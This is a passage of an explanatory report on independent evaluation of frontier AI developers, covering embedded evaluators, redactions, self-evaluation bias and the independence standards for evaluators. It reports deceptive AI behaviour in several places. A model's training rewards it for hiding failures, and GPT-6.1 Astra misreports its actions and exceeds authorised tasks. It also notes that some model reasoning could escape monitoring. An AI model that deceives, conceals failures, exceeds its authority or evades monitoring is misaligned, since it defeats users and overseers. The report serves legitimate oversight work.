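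The other agreement is with Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will analyse models during training to find and fix problems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, which is a fair description given that audience. The work may well make the models safer, but an official who wants to know how safe they are will probably learn more from the other three agreements.

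### Saying what the developer refused

The **right to disclose limits** lets an evaluator tell the public what the developer refused to show it or let it publish, and how those limits affected its conclusions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its pilot.

Suppose an evaluator asks for the records of ten training runs, and the developer provides seven. The evaluator finds nothing wrong with those seven, but one of the other three encouraged the model to deceive people. If the developer chose which runs to withhold at random, there was a 30% chance that they would include the bad one. If it chose them deliberately, the chance could have been 100%. An evaluator with the right to disclose limits on its access can report that it saw only seven of the ten runs. Otherwise, it might be able to write only that it found no problems in the runs it examined, and many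 readers would assume that it had examined them all.

Redactions are harder to deal with, especially when they remove the evidence and leave the conclusion. Suppose another evaluator randomly samples 500 tasks that a model failed during training and finds that in 60 of them (12%), the scoring software gave the model extra credit for hiding the failure. The evaluator concludes that the training encouraged concealment. The developer redacts the figures and examples, saying they reveal its training methods. The evaluator then adds a sentence stating that the developer removed the evidence and that readers can't judge how common the problem was.

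This is much better than a silent redaction. Readers know that somebody who saw the evidence found a problem, and that the developer did not or could not remove the conclusion. But they can't tell whether the figure was 12% or 0.2%, and an official deciding whether to intervene would need to know. The developer could also say publicly that the problem was trivial, and the evaluator couldn't reply with the figure.

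The same redaction does more damage when the conclusion is reassuring. If the evaluator had reported that training did *not* encourage concealment, readers would need to know how many tasks it had checked and how it had chosen them to judge that finding. If those details were redacted, the developer could quote a favourable finding that outsiders could not assess. Careful readers would be warned if the redaction were disclosed, but they still would not know whether the search had been thorough.

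Apollo Research is more optimistic about publishing conclusions alone. It argues that an independent evaluator can make a developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets, by reviewing sensitive material and reporting only its conclusion. This works if readers already trust the evaluator's judgement and independence, but it would work better if contracts protected the evaluator's right to publish basic figures. Publishing a figure such as "twelve per cent of 500 randomly chosen failures" would reveal little about how to train a model, while publishing the examples themselves might reveal a lot.

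Even an evaluator with a broad right to disclose the limits on its work can disclose only the limits it knows about. If it doesn't know to ask for a record, it can't report being refused it. The rules on talking to staff are therefore more important than they might seem, because an employee may be the only person who would mention the record.

### Employee-level access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

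Anthropic announced its first arrangement in mid-October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

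UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI, by contrast, has a list of approved employees. Anthropic also requires its evaluators to be independent of it. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, this means they cannot hold its shares or take its funding.

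METR's terms are not typical of Anthropic's other agreements. The company is creating three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first. It published a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

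Anthropic has therefore largely kept its promise to one evaluator. The exclusion of model architecture may matter, because some designs could let a model do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make it harder to monitor. The amount of work is a more immediate problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, which follow procedures established over decades. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

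Krell sells security services and was commenting on a press announcement, but evaluators at OpenAI had already run into a similar problem. Mother Jones reports that two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had a total of six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Employee-level access would not have solved this without more people or more time.

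OpenAI's November agreements are further from the pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, a restriction an actual employee would not face.

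In reply, OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and there is a process for getting official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads assurance at OpenAI, said the company was providing deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This seems to be true, since Apollo's access to training records goes well beyond what outside testers normally got in 2025. The agreements still fall short of Altman's pledge, as Mowshowitz concludes, though he welcomes them as valuable work by credible evaluators. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge.

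The pilots could still lead to employee-level access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 that gives evaluators broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni says he also worked on that investigation.

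Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI objected to their contact with outsiders. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

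In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI says its investigation "confirmed" that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. The three wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company responded with an internal memo and a public statement, saying it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to admitting evaluators.

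These statements don't establish who is right. Employees can mishandle secrets while talking to an evaluator, and a company can use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for being too candid. An outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what their instructions were, and whether OpenAI had treated similar cases the same way.

The dismissals could make evaluations worse even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders has a reason to say as little as possible. The researchers said in their letter that this was already happening. OpenAI's list of approved employees might help a little, because people on it know they are allowed to talk, but they also need to know what they may say. METR proposed in October that developers permit private interviews with staff. These would let an employee raise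 a problem without the company knowing who did, but would also make real leaks harder to detect.

### Why developers limit access

Developers' main worry is that information will reach their rivals. The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take what they learn inside one company to another. The concern is realistic, particularly as METR now has people inside Anthropic and agreements with OpenAI. Apollo presents work with several developers as an advantage, because an evaluator can pool expertise that no single developer would build up. An evaluator that knows more about how different companies train their models will probably be more useful to each of them, but also more worrying.

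Security is another reason, as it is with compulsory audits, because a model without safeguards would be especially dangerous if malicious people obtained it. Evaluators also take up staff time, and in the summer pilot employees had to accompany them on site.

Evaluators and their supporters can reply that developers should address most of these problems by handling information carefully rather than withholding it from the evaluator. The METR and Redwood pilot gave outsiders access to sensitive code on devices that stayed in the building. Tlaie and Farrell discuss technical safeguards for evaluators who work remotely. To guard against leaks when people change jobs, a contract can require an evaluator's employees to wait before joining a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company evidently thinks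 such rules can help.

The two sides' interests conflict most over publication. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. A person familiar with the talks said that the same information could be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. For example, the way a developer scores its models may be a commercial secret and also the reason a model learned to deceive. Secure laptops don't solve this problem, because someone still has to decide whether the public should see the information, and under most of these contracts the developer decides.

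Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what is being investigated. Few people would object to a developer removing a password or a customer's name from a report, but redaction is harder to settle when the developer says that evidence is a trade secret and the evaluator thinks it is merely embarrassing. A developer that promises not to redact evidence because it is embarrassing still has to judge its own motives. Transluce can take such disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which is an improvement, but nobody outside OpenAI's structure can overrule the company.

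*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that an evaluator may also need to keep its test questions private, because the developer might otherwise train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. NIST avoided this problem in TrojAI by running the tests itself. An embedded evaluator has deeper access and can examine training records, but it usually works on the developer's machines, which may expose its tests. It could hold back some questions and use them on the released model through the public interface, where the developer would find it harder to pick them out from millions of other requests.

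## Why self-evaluation yields weak evidence

A developer can avoid most of these disputes by evaluating its own models, and many evaluation conditions allow it to. Self-evaluation is cheap and quick, and the evaluators usually know the system better than anyone else. But the results are often weak evidence, even when everyone involved is honest.

### What makes evidence weak

A result is **weak evidence** for a claim if it is almost as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. In an invented example, 1,000 teams each build a safeguard for an AI model, and 100 of the safeguards are faulty. When the teams test their own work, they pass 90% of the faulty safeguards and 99% of the sound ones. A stricter test passes 20% of the faulty ones and 95% of the sound ones.

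| Test | Faulty safeguards that pass | Sound safeguards that pass | Share of all passes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 90 of 100 | 891 of 900 | 9.2% |
| Stricter test | 20 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 2.3% |

Before seeing any results, an official should estimate a 10% chance that a given safeguard is faulty. A pass on its builders' own test lowers that estimate only to 9.2%, while a pass on the stricter test lowers it to 2.3%.

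The self-evaluations gave the right verdict on 901 of the 1,000 safeguards, only one more than a test that passed every safeguard would have. A team could still truthfully say that its test was 90% accurate, so the self-evaluations might not look bad.

The **likelihood ratio** measures this weakness better than accuracy does. For a pass, it is the chance that a faulty safeguard passes, divided by the chance that a sound one does:

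- self-evaluation: 0.90 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.91
- stricter test: 0.20 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.21

A ratio of 1 would mean that a pass was no evidence that a safeguard was sound. Two people who disagree about how many safeguards are faulty to begin with can still agree on the ratio, because it describes only the test. The stricter test has a drawback: it rejects 45 sound safeguards, while the teams rejected only nine.

Even ten passes in a row on the self-evaluation would lower the chance of a fault only to about 4%, which is still higher than after a single pass on the stricter test. That figure assumes that each repeat has an independent chance of catching the fault, but if a team's questions miss a fault the first time, they will probably miss it again.

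### Three premises

The argument that a self-evaluation will usually resemble the weaker test has three premises:

1. The evaluated party chooses the questions.
2. It gains from a good answer.
3. It holds the records that others would need to check the answer.

The evaluated party usually chooses the questions, although NIST chose them in TrojAI, and a grantee that uses somebody else's benchmark gives up part of the choice. Letting the evaluated party choose would be a problem even if it didn't care about the result, because people tend to have the same blind spots when they test a system as when they build it. The company in the earlier hiring example overlooked applicants with career breaks both when it built its software and when it chose the test data. An outsider has blind spots too, but they are less likely to be the same ones.

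Whether the evaluated party gains from a good result depends on what the test is for. An engineer who tests a safeguard a month before release would much rather find a fault then than have a customer find it later. A team reporting to its funder, or a company that needs a pass before it can sell, has more reason to want good news. That preference can affect the result even if nobody lies. Staff are more likely to look for mistakes in the set-up when a score is disappointing, and they often find some, so they correct more of the mistakes that lowered the score than of those that raised it.

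The premise about records is the easiest one to change. Academic scientists also choose their own questions and gain from good answers, but other scientists can often repeat the work. A developer that published its questions, its code and all of the model's answers would be in a similar position, although some tests, such as those for biological weapons, are too dangerous to publish in full. Without these records, a sceptic depends on the evaluated party's cooperation, which can be refused. The Education Endowment Foundation, which funds trials of teaching methods in England, insisted on independent evaluation. Its *Do EEF trials meet the new ‘gold standard’?* reports that two evaluations fell through because the method's developer would not agree to this.

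If all three premises hold, a faulty safeguard has a good chance of passing, and outsiders are unlikely to find out. If outsiders can see the records, they may at least be able to tell which kind of test the evaluated party ran.

### Reporting the best result

An evaluated party that holds the records can also choose which results to report. Suppose a team builds a safeguard that does nothing at all, and measures its effect on 20 different kinds of deceptive answer, such as those about medicine or money. Each measure has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. If the measures are independent of one another, the chance of at least one spurious success is

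1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The team can then report that its safeguard reduces deceptive answers about medicine, and every number in the report could be correct. But a reader who sees only this measure has no reason to correct for the other 19. A reader who knew about them could demand stronger evidence for each measure, for example by accepting only results with at most a 0.25% chance of arising by luck, which would lower the chance of a spurious success across all 20 to about 5%.

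Researchers in other fields have left measures out of their reports. *Effects of emotionally oriented parental interventions*, a review of programmes for parents, rated a number of studies as having a high risk of bias because they presented results from only some of the scales they had used. The reviewers didn't know why the other results were missing, but thought it plausible that those results were insignificant or even negative. Whole studies can also go unreported. SREE (2020), an American society for education research, points out that a developer that commissions a study may choose not to release a disappointing report.

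A team can get a similar advantage from a single measure by running the test many times. Say that a detector catches 70% of deceptive answers on average, but that its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. (These figures are invented, and assume that the scores follow a normal distribution.) The best of ten runs will average about 73%. If the funder requires a score of at least 73%, the detector has only a 7% chance of reaching it in one run. The chance that at least one of ten runs reaches it is

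1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 50%

If the team reports only its best run, a test that would normally have caught the weak detector becomes a coin toss.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes selection of this kind on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. It found that a handful of developers could privately test several variants of a model before release and retract scores. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that even limited extra data from the Arena could produce a relative gain of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions. A model's score could therefore rise substantially without an equal improvement in its general ability.

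LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed several of the claims. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, and that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. It also said that the claim that private testing could add more than 100 points was based on numbers unrelated to Chatbot Arena. According to The Decoder, LMArena particularly disputed that submitting several variants automatically gives a developer an advantage.

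LMArena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this skips the most interesting point, which is that a company can still submit dozens of models, release the one that scores highest and leave the other scores unpublished.

LMArena's corrections cast doubt on the size of the effect, but Willison is right that they do not remove the selection. Some of the benefit is legitimate, because if the 27 variants differed in quality, choosing the best one gave users a better model, but the rest is luck. If all 27 had been equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), the top scorer would have looked about 20 points better than it was. New votes after the release would gradually correct this error, but the public would still not see how the other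 26 had scored.

Members of the public vote in Chatbot Arena, so it isn't self-evaluation in the usual sense. An outside test can still yield weak evidence if the evaluated party decides which results to disclose.

### Developers who test their own programmes

Much of the evidence on how self-evaluation affects results comes from social programmes, such as parenting courses and schemes to stop people reoffending, whose designers often help to evaluate them. Across 300 randomised trials of programmes to reduce individuals' offending, evaluators with a great deal of influence over the programme reported consistently and substantially larger effects than other evaluators. Of 12 earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) that looked for this pattern, 11 found it.

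The criminologist Manuel Eisner considered two explanations for this pattern in 2009, which Sherman and Strang (2009) summarise in their reply, *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*. The "cynical view" is that developers bias the analysis in favour of their own programme. The "high fidelity view" is that the programme really works better when its developer is there to make sure staff deliver it properly.

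Both explanations give a policymaker reason to discount the developer's figure. The extra effect may be a product of bias, or it may come from better delivery, in which case it is real but might disappear when a city buys the programme and its own staff run it. The same could happen with an AI safeguard that works only while its inventors are there to adjust it. An independent evaluator can remove the developer's bias but can't improve the delivery, so the two problems need different remedies.

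The usual comparison can't tell the explanations apart, because in the developers' studies they both deliver the programme and measure the result, and in the independent studies they do neither. The two roles have to be separated. In this invented example, the figures are reductions in reoffending:

| Who delivers the programme | Developer measures the result | Outsider measures the result |
|---|---|---|
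| Developer's staff | 20% | 18% |
| Ordinary staff | 12% | 10% |

Someone who saw only the 20% and 10% figures would know that the developer's result was twice as good, but not why. The other two figures show that delivery accounts for eight percentage points of the gap and measurement for two. Researchers could get figures like these by randomly assigning sites to the two kinds of staff and having both the developer and an outsider measure the results at every site.

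Medicine offers a partial test of this kind. In 16 trials with subjective outcomes, assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received exaggerated the effect by 68% on average compared with assessors who didn't, although the uncertainty was large (95% confidence interval 14% to 230%). Better delivery can't explain this, since both groups assessed the same trials. The assessors weren't necessarily the treatment's developers, so the result shows that expectations can distort measurement, but not how much of Eisner's pattern such distortion explains.

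Other results are mixed. Across 42 studies of police crime-prevention programmes, greater involvement by the evaluator was not associated with larger effects. *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program* cites later work by Eisner and a colleague on parenting and early family programmes, which found larger effects where a conflict of interest was likely, but the difference was not statistically significant. By contrast, *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion. An Updated Systematic Review* found that studies with independent evaluators had the smallest effect, 0.055 standard deviations, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

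A large body of favourable studies can be misleading if people with the same interest produced most of them, because they may all have made the same mistake. *How evidence-based is an 'evidence-based parenting program'?* reviewed trials of Triple P, a widely used parenting programme, and found only one study with no apparent conflict of interest. It also cites a large independent evaluation in Zurich that found no impact on children's behaviour.

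Sherman and Strang object that Eisner looked for bias in only one direction. An independent evaluator may want the attention that comes with debunking a popular programme, while a developer may work unusually hard to find harm in its own programme. Their example is a police patrol experiment in Kansas City, whose independent evaluators reported that extra patrols had no effect on crime. The experiment covered only 15 patrol areas, too few to detect an effect reliably. A later trial with 110 locations reached the opposite conclusion.

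Sherman and Strang's other counter-example is their own work on restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims. They analysed four trials in Canberra themselves and found an average effect of zero. Outsiders analysed eight more trials that Sherman and Strang had designed or directed, and found a modest but clear reduction in convictions. In the seven British trials, offenders who took part had 27% fewer reconvictions. One case can't refute an average tendency, and Eisner had already said that many programmes do well in independent trials. Sherman and Strang also acknowledge other possible reasons for the difference, including more disruption in how the Canberra police delivered the programme.

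The British trials also show that an evaluation can be hard to classify. The British government asked Sherman and Strang to comment on the independent evaluators' draft report. Sherman thought that the draft's method made success harder to detect, and he suggested analysing how often people reoffended, not just whether they did. The lead evaluator added this analysis, which produced the 27% figure. His suggestion may well have improved the report, but it also meant that the developer had helped to shape an independent result. Sherman and Strang say that almost none of the details about who did what had ever appeared in a written report. The review of school exclusion also couldn't establish the evaluator's role in six of the 32 studies it added.

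In these studies, developers often report larger effects than independent evaluators do. Bias is probably part of the reason, but nobody can yet say how large a part. The studies concern parents, pupils and offenders, so policymakers shouldn't apply percentages from them to an AI company's test results.

### What insiders can find

*In Support of Disciplined Passion* (Olds, 2009) defends developers who evaluate their own work. David Olds, who developed a programme of nurse visits for new mothers, argues that Eisner pays too little attention to how hard it is to develop a programme and make it work in new places. He prefers higher reporting standards, better peer review and better training to a system that discourages people who care about solving a problem from studying it. A premature outside evaluation could also lead people to abandon an idea that needed another year of work.

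AI developers have further advantages as evaluators. They can test a model every day while they train it, compare it with versions that no outsider has seen, and fix a fault before it harms anyone. Their staff know where the earlier model went wrong. Even a highly independent outsider would struggle to match this in five days.

Insiders sometimes also report results that cost their company money. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, and that in some of them GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had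 improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a model that tries harder to finish a job may also be more willing to exceed its instructions.

The invented example helps to explain why an unwelcome result like this deserves more weight than a pass. The teams failed 10 of the 100 faulty safeguards and only nine of the 900 sound ones. The chance that a safeguard is faulty after it fails its builders' own test is therefore

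10 ÷ (10 + 9) ≈ 53%

A pass barely changes the original 10%, but a failure on the same test raises it more than fivefold. People rarely fail their own work without good reason, so a failed self-evaluation deserves attention.

OpenAI's decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch isn't an independent finding. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name them. Outsiders can't tell how much worse it did, or whether OpenAI had passed earlier models by a lower standard. The company was also under heavy criticism over incidents with its agents, so appearing cautious may have had some commercial value. The tests most likely found a real problem, because shelving a flagship model just to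 appear cautious would be expensive. The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can fail a model, but not how many faulty models they pass, which anyone relying on a pass needs to know.

Anthropic's automation index, which uses the company's own models to estimate how much of its AI research Claude models lead, is a different case. It isn't clear which answer the company would prefer, since a high figure might impress investors and alarm regulators. The more serious problem is that the rating model may share the mistaken standards of the model that did the work. If it mistakes confident summaries for good research, for example, it will overrate Claude's contribution across the whole index, and rating more work will not correct the error. The index could still track a trend if Anthropic kept the same rating model and method. To check whether the figure itself is accurate, outside researchers could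 rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

Self-evaluation is therefore most useful for finding faults and deciding what to do next. The team building the deception detector could test 30 versions on its own questions, drop the 25 that did worst and send the rest to an outsider, whose time is more expensive. It wouldn't matter much if the scores were all five points too high, as long as they ranked the versions roughly correctly. A funder could use the same scores to decide which projects need a closer look, but it shouldn't treat a high score as proof that a detector works.

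If the funder stops paying every team that reports a failure, some teams will stop reporting failures. In the invented example, self-evaluation caught only 10 of the 100 faulty safeguards. If the teams hid half of those 10, the funder would hear about five.

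## What makes an evaluator independent

An outside evaluator can avoid many of the weaknesses of self-evaluation, but only if the developer can't steer the work. Independence has five parts: money, selection, access, editorial control and personal ties. Personal ties matter because an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer may go easy on it, even if the developer does nothing to encourage this.

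### How each part can fail

Few people would question the independence of an evaluator that a public body picks at random and pays a flat fee, and whose staff have no connection with the developer, see every record they ask for and publish what they like. Changing any one of these arrangements could undermine that independence.

If the developer offers a bonus for a pass, the evaluator loses money by finding a problem. Even without a bonus, an evaluator that gets 80% of its income from the developer's other contracts may worry about losing them.

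Selection can distort a result even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose the public body still pays but lets the developer choose from a list. One evaluator on the list gives a model three attempts at each hacking task, and the others give it 100. If the model succeeds on 2% of attempts at a task, the chance that it never succeeds is

0.98³ ≈ 94% with three attempts, and 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% with 100

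A developer that wants its model to look harmless can choose an evaluator that makes only three attempts and then truthfully reports that the model failed.

An evaluator who is discussing a job with the developer has a personal reason to be lenient, whoever pays for the evaluation. Organisations can have conflicts of interest too. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that the nonprofit supports AI companies in developing their safety policies. This work is useful and doesn't show that METR is lenient, but if METR judged whether one of those policies was adequate, it would partly be reviewing its own advice. California's AB 1405 will forbid this in the audits it covers.

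An evaluator with no such ties may still depend on the developer for what it needs to do its work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer can't restrict access when the evaluator tries to follow up a worrying result. It also warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine its independence.

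*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over an evaluation's design from control over the computing, data, funding and model access it needs. In 2025, for example, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing for an international exercise, but there is no record that it ran the models. Among 12 African projects, those that controlled the design but not these resources were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to continue testing without risking one's access as part of independence. The distinction is still useful because a developer can let an evaluator write every question and then cut off its access to the model.

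Editorial control is the easiest part of independence to overlook, because an evaluator can reach its own conclusion and still be unable to publish its reasons. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, but that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

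Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That may be a good reason, but outsiders must take much of METR's analysis on trust, and Anthropic chose whom to invite.

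### AEF-1 and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The reference list in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) names Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, as the standard's first author, and METR says its staff contributed. Evaluators therefore helped write the standard that people will judge them by. They know which restrictions cause trouble, but they also have a reason to avoid rules that they would break.

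AEF-1 comes with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Its conditions include the following:

- **Control (section 2.2).** The developer must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Conflicts of interest (section 2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose any that are relevant.
- **Shares (section 2.4(3)).** Disclosure extends to equity stakes, including a stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.
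- **Current jobs (section 2.4(5)).** The evaluator must say whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.
- **Technical access.** The evaluator needs at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internals.
- **Resources.** It needs enough computing power for exploratory and repeated tests, and enough time to be thorough.
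- **Analytic autonomy.** It decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results.
- **Transparency.** It explains its methods.

The conditions on access, resources and autonomy come from the summary by Adan and colleagues. None of the conditions listed here would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator that meets them. A developer that controls the evaluator fails section 2.2, but an evaluator with a conflict of interest can satisfy section 2.4 by disclosing it. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a finding, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

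The Forum set out tougher terms for embedded evaluators in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the number later passed 200. The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators should have full editorial control and should disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
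2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue after a bad report.
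5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except where this would expose sensitive data about customers or other third parties.

The fourth condition deals with future income, which a rule against bonuses doesn't cover. The second makes it harder for a developer to rely on a single friendly evaluator, although the developer can still choose all the evaluators.

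The letter allows redactions to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. The redaction process must have a time limit, but the removed passages could stay secret permanently. Anthropic could probably have defended its redactions to METR's report under these terms. The letter's demands on access go further than OpenAI's November agreements.

Several signatories run organisations that would gain work or influence if companies adopted the letter's proposals. They signed in a personal capacity, and the proposals are mostly sensible, but these signatories aren't neutral about whether more evaluators are needed.

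### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks many of these evaluators aren't independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that inspect those companies. Under its own policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider, fully informed of a conflict, would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suggests that the public might.

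After he wrote this on 28 November, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, and on 3 December he published a second essay about its gaps, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He objects that section 2.4(5) covers only jobs held during the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or has an offer to join it next month, could truthfully answer "No". The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

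Bak-Coleman's examples are real. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR seems to have told readers about them even though the checklist had no question on the subject. The Forum could fix the checklist by adding questions about past jobs and pending offers.

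He also points out that section 2.2 covers control by the developer but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify the company. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't specify whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines, under which a panellist with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

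He also complains that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. It is less clear which way such a stake would bias the results. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer a reassuring report, but many of these donors give because they fear an AI catastrophe, and they might prefer an alarming one. The stake matters only if the donor has some influence over the evaluator. Disclosure would take little effort and let readers judge for themselves, whereas banning all such donors could leave several evaluators without funds.

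Bak-Coleman's last major objection is that evaluators may soften their report on one model to get access to the next. This objection is the hardest to answer. Disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because every evaluator that wants future access has the same motive. Adan and colleagues cite similar work by Meredith Whittaker on how academics who depend on industry computing come under pressure even when nobody censors them.

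None of this proves that any particular evaluation was biased. Bak-Coleman shows that evaluators have conflicts of interest and that AEF-1 would miss some of them, but he doesn't compare the findings of conflicted evaluators with those of others. METR's report on Anthropic was unflattering, since it found that the company had been speeding up despite calling for a slower pace.

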